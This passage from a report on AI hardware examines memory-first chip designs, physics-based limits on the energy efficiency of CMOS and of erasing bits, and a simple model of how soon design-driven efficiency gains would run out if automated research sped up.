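Designers can still choose a better balance between arithmetic and memory. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, argue that mainstream GPUs have too much arithmetic and too little memory for generating text. *RPU* (2026) proposes a chip designed by allocating power and area to memory bandwidth first. The chip uses a version of high-bandwidth memory that holds less data but costs less and uses less energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* calls computing inside or next to the memory the most promising near-term remedy, and expects such chips to work alongside GPUs instead of replacing them.

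These proposals could raise the cap, but most of them need new memory chips or packaging, so experiments limit this work more than they limit work on tensor cores or number formats.

### The distance to physical limits

Estimates based on physics leave far more room than the table above. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimate how efficient chips made with today's kind of transistor, called CMOS, could become. They add up the energy of switching transistors and the energy of charging the wires between them:

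energy per operation = Q × N_T + C × L × N_W × V².

Q is the energy per switch and N_T is the number of switches per operation. C is the wire capacitance per unit length, L is the average wire length, N_W is the number of wires charged per operation, and V is the voltage. All these values are uncertain. The number of switches for a 4-bit operation, for example, could be from 30 to 3,000. Ho and colleagues therefore repeatedly drew random values from plausible ranges and looked at the spread of the results.

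The Princeton study's central estimate of the limit for 16-bit arithmetic is 290 trillion operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's 1.4 trillion. The likely range is 50 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. The B200 does 2.25 trillion dense 16-bit operations per joule, so the central estimate leaves a further gain of about 130x.

For 4-bit arithmetic, they estimate 5,000 trillion operations per joule, or 500 times what the B200 achieves. The gap is wider than at 16 bits because they assume that making numbers a quarter as long cuts the energy per operation by a factor of 16. The B200's peak rises only about 4.4x when it switches from 16 to 4 bits, because much of the chip doesn't shrink with the numbers.

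Chip designers probably can't achieve most of the 200x on their own. They can reduce the number of switches and shorten the wires, but the energy per switch, the capacitance and the minimum voltage depend mainly on manufacturing. The model assumes average wires of 12.5 to 190 nanometres, so it leaves out sending data to off-chip memory. Ho and colleagues describe the model as a first pass that needs a better treatment of wires and leakage.

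Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) adopts the 200x for current technology and adds a more distant limit based on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. That minimum allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Forethought assumes today's chips do about 10¹³, which leaves a factor of roughly three million. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle exceed that limit.

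A 200x gain is between seven and eight doublings, and a three-million-fold gain is about 21. Forethought calls its estimate a rough research note and leaves out costs and diminishing returns. Nobody knows how to build a processor that comes close to Landauer's limit, so the larger figure is little help in predicting the next decade.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* suggests that one source of progress will end earlier. It predicts that transistors will stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach about 0.7 nanometres.

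### When the gains would run out

The time until design gains run out depends on how much is left and how quickly researchers find it. If G is the remaining factor, there are n = log₂(G) doublings left. At the present pace of one doubling every d years, they last n × d years. If research becomes s times as fast, this falls to n × d / s. But if the gains take k generations of chips, and each generation takes at least m years, the total can't be less than k × m:

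time until the gains run out = the larger of (n × d / s) and (k × m).

The calculation below uses illustrative inputs. It assumes one doubling every two years from design alone. For comparison, the 8.1x return from the V100 to the B200, with shorter formats included, amounts to one doubling every 2.3 years. The calculation also assumes that each doubling takes one chip generation and that each generation includes eight months of unavoidable waiting, with five months to manufacture and bring up the first version and three to make a corrected one.

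| Remaining factor G | Doublings n | Research speed s | n × d / s | k × m | Gains run out after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1 | 8 years | 2.7 years | 8 years |
| 16 | 4 | 10 | 0.8 years | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 years | 1.3 years | 4 years |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 0.4 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

With G = 16, research that is ten times as fast would use up the gains three times as fast. Design alone would improve chips by a factor of 2.8 a year, compared with 1.4 at the present pace, but only for 2.7 years. After that, progress would depend on better manufacturing. Speeding up research by more than a factor of three would have no further effect, because the wait for each chip generation would already limit progress.

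A G of 16 is optimistic for programmable chips. It is four times the estimate from the table of remaining gains, so it would require a major new idea or a widespread switch to single-model chips. The rows with G = 4 fit the known improvements better.

The result also depends on the number of chip generations needed. If automated researchers could find all four doublings in simulation and put them into one chip, the minimum wait would fall to eight months. With research ten times as fast, the gains would then run out after 0.8 years. Doing this in one generation is more plausible for number formats, which researchers can test on existing GPUs, than for new packaging, where problems may appear only in production. A mixture of both might need two or three generations.

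Users would get the full benefit later, because factories need time to replace the older chips. Forethought estimates that factories would need about a year to print as many new chips as are already in use, based on NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips, which has recently doubled about every 12 months.
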